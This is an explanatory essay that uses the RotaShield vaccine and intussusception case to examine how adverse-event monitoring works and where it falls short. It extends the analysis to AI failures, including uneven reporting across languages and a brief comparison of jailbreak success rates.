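Health authorities have collected reports of side effects for decades. In the United States, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) takes reports of illness after vaccination from manufacturers, doctors and families. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* states that many of the reported illnesses have other causes, so the reports can only suggest what to investigate.

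RotaShield, licensed in August 1998, was the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In rare cases the vaccine caused intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into the next and blocks it.

Earlier trials had given a faint hint of this. Across 27 trials of several rotavirus vaccines, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants had the blockage, compared with 1 of 4,633 given a placebo. If the vaccines had no effect, at least five of the six cases would still fall in the much larger vaccinated group about 39% of the time. All five also followed a second or third dose, but the risk later proved highest after the first, so some or all of them may have been coincidences.

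Only about 7,000 infants had received RotaShield itself before licensing. CDC later estimated that the vaccine caused one or two extra cases of intussusception per 10,000 infants. At that rate, a group of 7,000 has a 25–50% chance of containing no extra cases. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* notes that the trials were not designed to assess this risk. But the package insert listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and VAERS had a search term for it, so officials were watching for it.

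The investigation began on 27 May 1999, after nine reports of intussusception, according to Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues (2001) in *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine*. There were 15 reports by 7 July, and infants had received roughly 1.5 million doses by the start of June. CDC calculated in *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* that chance alone would produce 14 to 16 cases in the week after a dose, so the number of reports was not alarming in itself.

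However, doctors don't report every case to VAERS, so the true number could have been much higher. Two early studies also suggested that the vaccine raised the risk. At Kaiser Permanente, a health care provider in northern California, infants had the blockage about 5.7 times as often in the week after a dose as unvaccinated infants did, though there were so few cases that the 95% interval ran from 0.7 to 50. In Minnesota, the rate soon after vaccination was about the same as in California.

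None of this was conclusive, but in July CDC recommended postponing the vaccine. Waiting carried little risk because the next rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country.

Murphy and colleagues then compared 429 infants who had suffered the blockage with 1,763 healthy infants of the same age. They found that a first dose multiplied the odds of a blockage by about 22 over the following 3 to 14 days. They estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 vaccinated infants. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October 1999.

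Monitoring limited the harm but couldn't prevent all of it. The full course was three doses, so 1.5 million doses went to between 500,000 and 1.5 million infants. At one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants, the vaccine probably caused between 50 and 300 blockages. All 15 infants in the first reports recovered, but eight needed surgery.

Merck then added the missing test while developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes a trial of about 70,000 infants, designed mainly to look for bowel blockage. Staff contacted families 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose, and a safety board could recommend stopping the trial if too many vaccinated infants had the blockage. In simulations, a vaccine as risky as RotaShield had an 85–91% chance of reaching that limit, while a harmless one had a 6% chance. The trial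 found a similar risk of blockage with the vaccine and the placebo.

That result made a risk as large as RotaShield's unlikely, but it couldn't rule out a much smaller one. Later monitoring linked RotaTeq and a similar vaccine, Rotarix, to one or two extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 infants, according to *Global epidemiology of vaccine-associated intussusception in children and adolescents, 1968 to 2024*. At that rate, less than one extra case would be expected among the roughly 35,000 infants who received RotaTeq in the trial.

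### When monitoring can replace a missing test

RotaShield was well suited to monitoring. A baby with a blocked bowel is visibly ill and usually ends up in hospital, where doctors can confirm the diagnosis with an X-ray. The blockages tended to follow soon after a dose, and researchers knew how common they were in unvaccinated infants. Officials could also stop the vaccinations quickly.

Monitoring can replace a missing test only if people notice the harm, report it, trace it to the product and stop it before much more occurs. If each of the first three steps succeeds half the time, only one in eight harms leads to a useful report. By the time a company has ten such reports, its product will have harmed about 80 people. That many cases may be acceptable if the harm is a mild rash, but not if it is a fatal overdose.

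Other products do much worse on these conditions. A patient who gets a false negative for chlamydia has no reason to complain about the test. When someone dies after talking to a chatbot, the family may learn of the death at once but need the chat logs to connect it to the product. People quickly noticed and traced the CrowdStrike crashes, but millions of computers had already gone down.

Even a published warning may not lead to a fix. Gaikwad gives the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood. Makers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that Black patients had dangerously low oxygen despite a normal reading nearly three times as often as white patients. Other researchers had documented the problem in 2005, but no fix followed.

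Withdrawing a product can also do harm. Rotavirus put about 50,000 American children in hospital each year. If the roughly four million babies born in the US in a year had all received the RotaShield vaccine, it would have caused 400 to 800 bowel blockages but prevented far more hospital stays. The US could manage without the vaccine partly because rehydration prevents most severe complications. In countries where many children died of rotavirus for lack of such care, the vaccine might still have been worth its risk.

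### Whose failures get reported

Gaikwad argues that whether developers hear about an AI failure depends on who reports it, in which language and through which institution. If so, faster patching would fix well-reported failures sooner but would not reveal the others.

Gaikwad accepts that patching has helped reduce known gaps, and points to a 2023 study that jailbroke GPT-4 in 79% of cases, compared with 9.3% unsafe answers in Gaikwad's own test of Llama-3.1-8B in five languages. But the two studies used different companies' models and different methods, so the difference between their results doesn't measure the effect of patching. To measure that, researchers would have to give successive versions of one model the same requests in the same languages. Even then, a large improvement might be limited to the languages that researchers had already tested and written about.

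Gaikwad would drop the objection if evidence showed that developers learn of harms in other languages and repair them as quickly as in English. A company could partly check this by comparing the time from report to repair in each language. But its records would include only reported harms, so it would also need speakers of those languages to examine a sample of ordinary conversations.
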